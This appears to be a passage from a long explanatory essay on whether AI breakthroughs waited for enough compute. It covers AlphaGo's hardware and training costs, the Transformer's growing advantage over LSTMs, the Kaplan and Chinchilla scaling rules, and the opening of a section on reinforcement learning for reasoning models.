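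In December 2014, two groups independently published results from much larger networks. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, spent four days training an eight-layer network that predicted 44% of moves. They wrote that they were "limited primarily by running time", because a bigger network was almost always more accurate.

The other group, which included Sutskever and several future members of the AlphaGo team, had 50 GPUs. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015) reports that the group's 12-layer network, with 2.3 million weights, predicted 55% of moves. It beat GnuGo in 97% of games without search, by playing the move it rated most likely. The gap between 44% and 55% exaggerates the effect of size, because Clark and Storkey deliberately did not show their network the previous moves, which are a strong hint about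 where an expert will play next.

Maddison and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they trained networks of several sizes on the same games.

| Layers | Filters per layer | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

The smallest of these networks had the training methods and data of 2014, yet it was only about as accurate as the networks of 2008 and slightly less accurate than Aya, a pattern-based program (38.8%). Nearly all of the improvement in Go came from making the network bigger, whereas Karpathy found that LeCun's digit reader could improve greatly without getting any bigger. The accuracy figures from 2008 and 2014 come from different collections of games, so that comparison is rough, but the table alone shows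 an old method going from very weak to very strong as the network grows. This is the best evidence in this case that earlier attempts failed because they lacked scale.

### What more hardware did for AlphaGo

DeepMind also measured how AlphaGo's strength varied with its hardware, giving it two seconds per move. In the weakest set-ups, its rating was about 2,200.

| Processors (CPUs) | GPUs | Elo rating |
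|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Fan Hui's rating was 2,908, and he lost to the version with 176 GPUs. On the eve of the match against Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that the version with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and another leading program, Zen. No earlier Go program he could find had used anything like 280 GPUs. He concluded that much of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs came from its hardware. He also thought the same algorithms would probably not have been enough for a superhuman program ten or twenty years earlier.

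The table supports him less than it seems to. Adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, while the next 278 GPUs and almost 1,900 CPUs added only 430. With one GPU, the two networks had to share it and probably could not keep up with the search. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone, enough to win 99% of games. The comparison is rough because Crazy Stone's rating comes from games with five seconds per move. Still, a single machine with two GPUs was enough to beat every earlier program easily. AlphaGo needed the large cluster only for extra strength against professionals.

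AlphaGo gained more from its value network than from running on a cluster. The value network added 474 Elo points on a machine with 8 GPUs, whereas going from 8 GPUs to 280 added 278.

Brundage's observation about the range of human ability at Go holds up better. Hardware alone took one program from amateur to professional strength, so that range may be quite narrow. A program that improves steadily could cross it quickly, which would look like a sudden breakthrough. Before the match against Lee Sedol, Brundage extended the trend to about five minutes of thinking time per move and got a rating near 3,500, close to Lee's. But DeepMind also improved the program in the five months between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches, so the result is not a clean test of his extrapolation.

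### The earliest year it could have worked

DeepMind used 50 GPUs to train the first policy network for about three weeks, a copy of it through self-play for a day, and the value network for a week. In total, this took about 1,450 GPU-days, equivalent to about four years on a single GPU.

Silver and colleagues do not give a total in FLOP, but it can be estimated from the size of the networks. The policy network has about 3.9 million weights and applies nearly all of them at each of the 361 points on the board. Processing one position therefore takes about 2.8 × 10^9 FLOP, and training on it takes three times as much. Training the first policy network on 340 million batches of 16 positions took about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Playing the 30 million games for the value network took about another 2 × 10^19, assuming 250 moves per game, and training the value network took about 1.5 × 10^19. The total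 is close to 10^20 FLOP, more than sixty times the most that AlexNet can have used.

A team that already knew how to build AlphaGo could have afforded the compute to train it well before 2015. A hundred GTX 580s, the gaming cards used to train AlexNet, would have cost about $50,000 at their launch price in late 2010. Running at a sixth of their top speed, they would have done the required 10^20 FLOP in about six weeks. When Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, its best cards were about a quarter as fast, so a hundred of them would have needed six months. In 2002, the Japanese government's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer for climate research, ran at about 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP per second and could have done the training in a month.

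The compute needed to play was not much of an obstacle either. On a single machine with 8 GPUs, AlphaGo had almost the same rating as Fan Hui, the European champion, and a team with slower cards could have used more of them or asked for longer games. A well-informed team could therefore have matched him by about 2008 with generous funding, or by about 2011 on a university budget. Beating Lee Sedol would have taken more resources, but it would probably have been possible within a few years of those dates.

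AlphaGo therefore came about four years after the compute for it became cheap, seven or eight years after it became affordable, and thirteen years after the first machine that could have done the job. These lags are close to those for AlexNet. However, they are overstated because they assume that the imaginary team already knew what would work. DeepMind compared networks of several widths, tried unsuccessfully to train the value network on human games, and ran long tournaments between versions. If each full attempt takes four GPU-years, twenty attempts take eighty, and that much compute became cheap later than the compute for the final run.

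### Successors that needed more compute, then less

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without any human games, starting with random moves and playing only against itself. Its rating was 5,185, over 1,500 points above the best human's, according to *Truth from Zero* (2017). The largest version played 29 million games in 40 days, running 1,600 simulations per move with a much bigger network. That works out to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, some three thousand times as much as the original AlphaGo used.

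DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. It used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips to generate the practice games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Few other organizations could afford this, but Facebook could, and it described its open copy of the method in *ELF OpenGo* (2019). Facebook's program won all twenty of its games against top professionals after training on about 2,000 GPUs for roughly two weeks.

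The order in which these programs arrived fits the claim that breakthroughs come when enough compute becomes available. The first method needed 10^20 FLOP and a library of human games. The second, which came eighteen months after the match with Lee Sedol, needed no human games but far more compute.

But the compute required soon fell. In 2019 David Wu released KataGo, which improved the self-play training method in several ways. It surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's compute. Those GPUs could have performed at most about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. With KataGo's methods, about 1,200 GTX 580 cards running at a third of their top speed could have trained a superhuman Go program in three months. At the launch price, the cards would have cost about $600,000.

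A method therefore has no fixed compute requirement. The first team to succeed usually uses much more compute than necessary, and later teams discover how much they can cut. An estimate based on AlphaGo Zero would put the date when enough compute became available years later than one based on KataGo, although both programs learned Go from its rules alone.

### Money, game records and better networks

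Compute was one of several advantages DeepMind had over earlier Go programmers. Brundage put the team at 15 to 20 people, while one or two people had written most other Go programs, and he thought an effort of this size ought to produce a jump in performance. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (2016) held that AlphaGo combined well-known methods with excellent engineering and contained no genuinely new insights. This is a little unfair to the work on the value network. When DeepMind trained the network on complete human games, it memorised their outcomes and did badly on new ones, with an error of 0.37 on new positions and 0.19 on those it had seen. Training it on one position from each of 30 million self-play games changed these errors to 0.234 and 0.226. The fix was simple, but DeepMind had to diagnose the problem and needed the machines to generate the games.

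Google's money explains why DeepMind was first, and probably why AlphaGo came in 2015 and 2016 instead of a year or two later. A strong move predictor was much cheaper to build than AlphaGo, so money does not explain why nobody had one in 2012.

Game records are a weaker explanation. DeepMind used about 160,000 games from KGS, and most such games had been available for years. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) used a similar KGS collection, in which about 145,000 of the 172,000 games were from before 2012. They also trained a program on about 75,000 games from a commercial collection of mostly professional play, and it was stronger than the one trained on KGS games. AlphaGo Zero later showed that human games reduce the compute needed but aren't necessary.

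The third candidate explanation is progress in image recognition. By 2014, deeper networks had cut the error rate on ImageNet to 7%, less than half of AlexNet's, and Maddison and colleagues cite this progress as a reason to expect similar networks to do well at Go. Their own network was a plain stack of convolutional layers with rectified units, which required no technique invented after AlexNet. The 2014 advance mainly gave people a reason to try large networks on Go. On this account, progress in Go depended on image recognition to prove the method, which in turn depended on cheap GPUs. Compute still matters, but part of the delay in Go was the roughly two years it took for a result to spread from one field to another.

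### How close other groups were

Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu at Facebook came closest to an independent success. Their program, darkforest, used a 12-layer network trained on four GPUs in about two weeks. It predicted 57% of expert moves, the same share as DeepMind's best network. From August 2015 it played on the KGS Go server without any search and reached first or second amateur dan, roughly the level of a good club player. With a modest tree search, their best version won 95.5% of its games against the free program Pachi. Tian and Zhu admitted that it was still well behind the leading commercial programs, which ranked at sixth dan.

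Other Go programs were catching up quickly, though. By January 2016, according to Brundage, darkforest with tree search had a solid fifth-dan rank, two or three ranks higher than a few months before. An experimental version of Zen had briefly reached seventh dan, reportedly by adding neural networks. These programs lacked a value network, and AlphaGo was already playing at professional level. But at least four groups were training large networks for Go within about a year of each other, and two of them published their first results in the same month. We would expect this if cheap hardware and the example of image recognition had become available to everyone at once. Without DeepMind, another group's program would probably have beaten a top professional within a few years. We can't tell how many years from later programs, since every programmer could read DeepMind's paper from January 2016.

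### Forecasts

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in the strength of such programs and predicted that they would surpass humans in four years. Brundage notes that he was only one year off. Coulom told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take another ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also estimated about ten years in 2014, assuming that programs would keep improving by one dan a year. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most.

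Yamashita's forecast was nearly right about the year, but that makes it look better than it was. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks that anyone who repeated the calculation in early 2015 would have got a later date. Neural networks then sped up progress enough to make up for the slowdown, and Yamashita's trend contained no information about that method.

### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

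In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance very abruptly, debated AlphaGo with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a small technical change with a large effect, because it added little to existing methods but broke the trend in Go. He inferred that gradual progress in the underlying technology does not guarantee gradual progress in what AI systems can do.

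Christiano replied that Go had improved quickly because so few people had worked on it before. DeepMind put far more engineering into its first version than anyone had put into a Go program. He also doubted that the jump was very large. Programs had gained about one handicap stone a year since 1980, and he estimated that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the programs of 2012. One of those stones came from the extra hardware it used during play. By this measure, AlphaGo's improvement was roughly in line with the earlier trend.

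Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit after the fact because they made the curve look smooth. He thought that going from a strong amateur to the best in the world in four years was an enormous leap on any sensible measure. Christiano answered that the graph he was using was older than AlphaGo. But when he redid the calculation in Elo points, he moved much closer to Yudkowsky's view. He put AlphaZero 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five. After allowing for hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he guessed that DeepMind had been about ten years ahead of the trend.

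He kept his main point that jumps like this happen in small, neglected fields and become rare once an industry is spending heavily. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive step towards very powerful AI might itself look more like a new invention than like the steady growth of an industry, and we cannot tell from Go whether it would.

At 200 points of progress a year, DeepMind's own ratings put the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui six years ahead of Crazy Stone, and the version with two GPUs four years ahead. So extra hardware during play accounts for at most about two years of the jump, and Brundage gave it too much weight. The rest came from larger networks, the value network and a bigger team. Christiano and Brundage are probably right that investment was the main reason all of this came together in a single program. But sudden investment is no easier to predict from a trend line than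 a sudden insight, so someone forecasting AlphaGo in 2014 would have learned more from DeepMind's hiring plans than from the price of graphics cards.

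## The Transformer and compute-optimal training

The Transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, where it displaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997. Researchers have since compared the two designs by training both with many different amounts of compute, which makes the Transformer the best-documented case of a method whose advantage grows with compute.

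### Reading in order and reading all at once

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An LSTM goes through the tokens in order and keeps a fixed-length list of numbers as its memory of the text so far. At each token, it calculates how much of the memory to erase, what to add and how much to pass on to the next layer. The memory after token 50 depends on the memory after token 49, so a chip cannot start on token 50 until it has finished token 49. Anything useful in the first token also has to survive 49 updates to affect the fiftieth.

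A Transformer has no running memory. For every token, it calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It uses these to determine what information each token takes from the others.

1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each token, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the length of the lists, which stops them from getting too large.
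2. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. It adds up the values of all the tokens in these proportions.

For a whole text this is a single formula, in which Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, d is the length of a query and "softmax" is the second step:

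attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A Transformer that predicts text also ignores all later tokens, since otherwise it could look up the answer.

Within a layer, no token's result depends on another's, so a chip can process the whole text in a few large matrix multiplications, which suits GPUs very well. For a text of n tokens, a recurrent layer such as an LSTM needs n steps in a row, whereas an attention layer needs the same small number of steps for any length. The total work grows as n × d² in a recurrent layer and n² × d in an attention layer, where d is now the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. With 50 tokens and a list of 512 numbers, the recurrent layer needs about 13 million operations and the attention layer about 1.3 million. Above 512 tokens, attention needs more operations than recurrence, though it still runs in parallel.

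The parallelism helps in training, when the whole text is known in advance, but a Transformer still generates text one token at a time.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size, but did worse on later ones. We would expect this if the LSTM's weakness is its memory.

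### The compute for the first Transformer was already there

Vaswani and colleagues trained a smaller Transformer in 12 hours and a larger one in three and a half days, both on eight GPUs. On English-to-German translation, the smaller one scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Google's LSTM-based system had scored 24.6 with seven times the compute. On English-to-French, the smaller Transformer scored lower than the older systems, and only the larger one scored higher.

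The smaller Transformer model used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about twice the maximum AlexNet could have used in 2012. The two gaming cards in Alex Krizhevsky's bedroom, running at full speed, could have trained it in twelve days. A student therefore had enough compute to train the model five years before the method appeared.

Several of the Transformer's parts did not exist in 2012. Attention first appeared in 2014 as an addition to recurrent translation networks, residual connections in 2015 and layer normalisation in 2016. Compute for the final training run was clearly not the last thing missing. Compute for experiments is a better candidate, since Vaswani's team tried a great many variants. Fifty variants at 12 hours each take 25 days, but would have taken over a year and a half on Krizhevsky's machine.

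Parallel hardware probably also influenced what researchers looked for. ByteNet and ConvS2S, two translation systems from 2016 and 2017, used convolutions to avoid reading text in order, and Vaswani and colleagues describe them as sharing the Transformer's goal. Several groups were trying to remove the recurrent step at about the same time, which fits the moderate form of the timing claim.

### Compute-equivalent gain as a function

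*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain of a method as a function of compute, f(C), although people usually quote it as one number. Training the old method with C FLOP gives the same performance as training the new one with C / f(C) FLOP. For example, if f(10^17) is 10, an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP does as well as a Transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP.

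If f grows with C, a small experiment understates the gain at larger C. The new method's enabling compute is the value of C at which f rises above 1.

Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group, most of whom work at MIT, tried to find the individual changes whose gains would multiply to 22,000.

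They began with ablations, experiments in which they replaced one component of a Transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured the effect.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for adjusting the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the units' fixed function | 1.17 |
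| Best instead of worst schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

None of these gains comes close to 22,000, and they do not multiply. If they did, a "retro" Transformer with four components changed back to older versions would have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Generous allowances for better data, better tokens and one other technique raised the total to about 76-fold.

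### How the gap between LSTMs and Transformers grows

The group then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. The group compared the models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 5.3 is as bad as guessing among 200 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.4 is as bad as guessing among about 80. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the group estimated this unavoidable loss at 1.9.

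The avoidable part fell steadily with compute C, but at different rates:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Ten times more compute removes 19% of a Transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of an LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The retro Transformer, with an exponent of 0.089, improved at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so the small changes since 2017 seem to help about equally at every scale tested.

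Extrapolating to the compute of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times between LSTMs and Transformers. Extrapolating to the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of a notable model in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, a correction to how developers sized their models contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the total should be measured by their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes account for 88% of the total, and the gains from both grow with compute. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, all the progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of only 20.

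These totals depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that Gundlach and colleagues apply the experimental results to compute about five orders of magnitude beyond the range of the experiments. Even the figure of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, because the fitted line reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, while the largest LSTM, with 20.5 million weights and 40 training tokens per weight, used about 10^17. The total of 3,360 would fall to 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave this total as 6,930.

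The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because the field spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that thorough tuning might narrow the gap. Tuning is unlikely to close it, since even a much smaller difference in exponents would leave the architecture as the largest single item in the total.

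If the result is roughly right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions after 2017 was one invention, the Transformer, becoming more valuable as compute budgets grew. That would explain why it took over so completely, but not why it arrived in 2017, which depends on how much compute it needs before its advantage begins.

### Where the Transformer starts to win

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes two figures from an earlier version of the MIT group's paper, a gain of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 28 at 10^17. They are enough for a rough estimate of the enabling compute. Suppose the gain follows a power law, where C₀ is the compute at which it equals 1:

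f(C) = (C / C₀)^p

Between the two points, compute grows by a factor of 100 and the gain grows by a factor of 28 / 6 = 4.67, so p = log 4.67 / log 100 ≈ 0.33. At the first point, (10^15 / C₀)^0.33 = 6, so 10^15 / C₀ is about 210 and C₀ is about 5 × 10^12 FLOP. The fitted lines in the current version give an exponent of 0.28 and cross at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP, which is practically the same answer.

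LeCun's 1989 workstation would have taken about eight months to perform 5 × 10^12 FLOP. Moravec estimated that a typical AI program in 1998 had 500 MIPS available, which would have cut the time to about three hours, assuming one FLOP per instruction. On this extrapolation, Transformers would have beaten LSTMs on ordinary machines in 1998, the year after the LSTM appeared, so there was no hardware threshold left to cross between then and 2017.

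However, the advantage would have been easy to miss. The formula gives a gain of 1.3 at 10^13 FLOP, and the gain reaches 2 only at about 4 × 10^13. Putting the normalisation in the wrong place reduces the gain by a factor of 1.87 in the MIT ablations, so one poor choice could have made the better design look worse. Forethought argues that this is why more compute makes such methods easier to discover. In 2026, even a very badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM, because a large mistake might only reduce its gain from 1,000 to 100. This suggests a looser version of the timing claim, in which more compute gradually raises the chance that somebody notices a good method.

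None of this can safely be applied to 1998. The MIT group fitted its lines only to results above 10^16 FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimated crossing point of 5 × 10^12 FLOP. At the crossing point, the best model would have roughly 200,000 weights. That is about four for each of the 50,257 tokens in the experiments' vocabulary, with none left for the rest of the network. A researcher in 1998 would have used single letters or a much smaller vocabulary. Nobody has measured how the two designs compare in that setting, but the experiment would take little compute and is worth running. There is also some evidence against an early crossing, because *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small sizes.

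### Kaplan's rule and its correction

The second change counted in the MIT group's total is in how developers divide a compute budget. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concluded in 2020 that most of any extra compute should go into model size. They advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was also trained on 300 billion tokens.

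Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and reached a different conclusion. They estimated the best division in three ways. They looked for the lowest loss along many training runs, compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and fitted this formula to all the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

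E is the unavoidable loss, the second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is for too little text. Compute is best divided when making the model 1% larger would lower the loss as much as adding 1% more text, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). The group found α and β to be similar, so both exponents are close to one half, and a developer with four times the compute should double both the model and the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when α and β are this similar, the best ratio of tokens to weights stays at about 20 as compute grows. GPT-3 had fewer than 2 tokens per weight.

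With the fitted values (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), Gopher's penalty for size is 0.05 and its penalty for lack of text is 0.25. DeepMind tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size trained on over four times as much text, for about the same compute. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to less than Gopher's. Chinchilla beat Gopher as expected, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), other groups have since found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, although the best ratio depends on the quality of the text.

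Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule exactly. It gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute needed under Kaplan's rule, relative to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The two rules agree almost perfectly at 10^19 FLOP, and most of Kaplan's models were small. The mistake became expensive as budgets grew. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, was smaller than Kaplan's rule would have made it, but by Hoffmann's formula it still used about three times as much compute as a well-proportioned model would have needed to reach the same loss. Nobody had much reason to look for the error before 2020. Once it cost millions of dollars, DeepMind found it quickly and published the correction less than two years after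 GPT-3. This is one of the clearest cases of growing compute making a discovery worth pursuing.

But the error could be found without a huge machine. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million weights and then removed its causes one by one. They tracked the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows with compute C as C^a.

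| Set-up (each row keeps the corrections above it) | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up at the start of training for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Batch size and other settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

Kaplan and his colleagues found an exponent of 0.88, which they reduced to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size. All three mistakes hurt the smallest models most, which made large models look like a better use of compute than they were. Hoffmann's group had blamed a fourth cause, the way training settings changed during each run, but correcting it barely changed the exponent.

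Porian's largest comparisons used 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP per run, about as much as the larger Transformer of 2017. A careful enough team could therefore have found the right rule before anyone trained GPT-3, although Porian's team had the advantage of already knowing the answer. The compute mattered more as a reason to look for the rule than as a means of finding it.

### Other methods that may depend on scale

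Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, sorted well-known improvements to language models into compute-dependent methods, which help a lot at large scale but help little or even do harm at small scale, and compute-independent methods, which help at every scale. They classed the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimated its gain at 20 to 50 from published results. Mixture-of-experts models (7 to 11), sparse attention (4.8 to 7) and multi-query attention (about 1 in training) were also compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods gave smaller gains, such as about 1.7 each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation.

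Josephson (2025), a member of the team, wrote in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute "to develop and validate". If that is right, the strong or moderate form of the timing claim would hold for the methods that matter most.

The team's experiments give this little support. They trained two sizes of a GPT-2-style model, with about 50 million and 110 million weights.

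| Method | Their classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues did not measure the gain from the two most important compute-dependent methods, the Transformer and mixture-of-experts. They did not train an LSTM to compare with the Transformer, and their models were too small for mixture-of-experts. Neither of the two compute-dependent methods they did test reached a gain of 1. Multi-query attention is also an odd choice for a test of training efficiency, because its purpose is to save memory when a trained model generates text.

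The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods also changed with scale, falling by almost half from the smaller model to the larger. The gain of 0.96 reported for sparse attention looks wrong, because sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified larger model (3.42 against 3.54), which should give a gain above 1 by the team's own definition. In any case, the experiment tested only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart, so it cannot show much about scale.

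The history also counts against Josephson's conclusion. Vaswani's team demonstrated the Transformer with at most 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and AlphaGo had already used about four times that. The Transformer's gain may grow enormously with compute, but its inventors could tell it was good without seeing the large gain. Josephson mentions a similar objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, that people can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that what leading companies now call a small experiment would have been a huge one a few years ago. That is true, but the Transformer took little compute by the standards of its time.

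Mixture-of-experts is a better example of a method that improves with scale. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have a huge number of weights while using only a fraction of them for any one token. The idea dates from 1991. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant 2x gain, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimates a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20x gain at 10^20 FLOP.

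Hoffmann and colleagues cite an earlier study, from 2022, in which the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew. But the researchers trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan's group had, and Hoffmann's group suspected that this made the experts look worse than they were. The later results, which contradict that study, are more convincing. If they are right, more than 88% of past progress depends on scale.

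Some methods lose their value as compute grows. Forethought mentions a study in which data filtering, the practice of discarding low-quality text before training, helped at small compute budgets but became harmful with enough compute. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models can therefore adopt methods that fail at larger scales, as well as reject methods that would work there.

### Byrnes's reading of the record

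The AI researcher Steve Byrnes takes the MIT results further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks the Transformer made a huge difference, and that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have together raised compute efficiency by a factor of perhaps 10, or about 30% a year. People often say that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every six to eight months, which would imply a factor of at least 4,000 over the same eight years. Byrnes attributes the rest to better training data, engineering that keeps larger and larger clusters busy, and the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. He treats longer context windows and training by reward separately because he does not know how to express them as savings in compute.

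Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model, and his factor of 10 is a guess. One commenter objected that Gundlach's group had tested only six innovations, while recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others, including an optimiser called Muon that alone gives a factor of about 2. A member of the group replied that the paper covers only the years up to 2023. Byrnes had first estimated a factor of 3 to 5, and raised it to 10 after such comments. Even a factor of 50 would be much smaller than the gains that people usually attribute to algorithms.

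He offers two reasons why the correction to Kaplan's rule took until 2022. The error did little harm until training runs became very large, and finding it required many compute-intensive runs. Hoffmann's experiments used a great deal of compute, but Porian's results weaken the second reason, so the first probably explains most of the delay.

Byrnes is mainly interested in an older disagreement about how quickly machine learning researchers approach the best results that their hardware and data allow. On one view, they get close soon after they start working seriously on a problem. On the other, getting there takes thousands of person-years of small discoveries. He thinks the history of language models supports the first view, which would make compute and data the main limits on progress most of the time. But he makes an exception for new paradigms, which may take a long time to find even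 when the hardware is ready. The Transformer looks like one of the exceptions, because its first training run was modest and hardware that a student could afford had been sufficient for five years before it appeared.

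## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and the quality of the base model

Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and it seems to do almost nothing if that model is too weak. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, thought the method would have gained almost nothing on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he compared this to a pigeon, which would still be bad at chess after thinking about it for a thousand years. But he also thought that reasoning models "could have happened earlier". If he is right on both points, base models had to reach a certain quality before the method would work, and they reached it some time before anyone made good use of them.

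### The training loop

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published a detailed account of this kind of training, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The training loop takes each question through four steps.

1. The model writes 16 worked answers. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases.
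3. The program works out how far each reward lies above or below the average of the 16.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

The strength of each push, called the advantage, is:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. The procedure also limits how far one step can change an answer's probability, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

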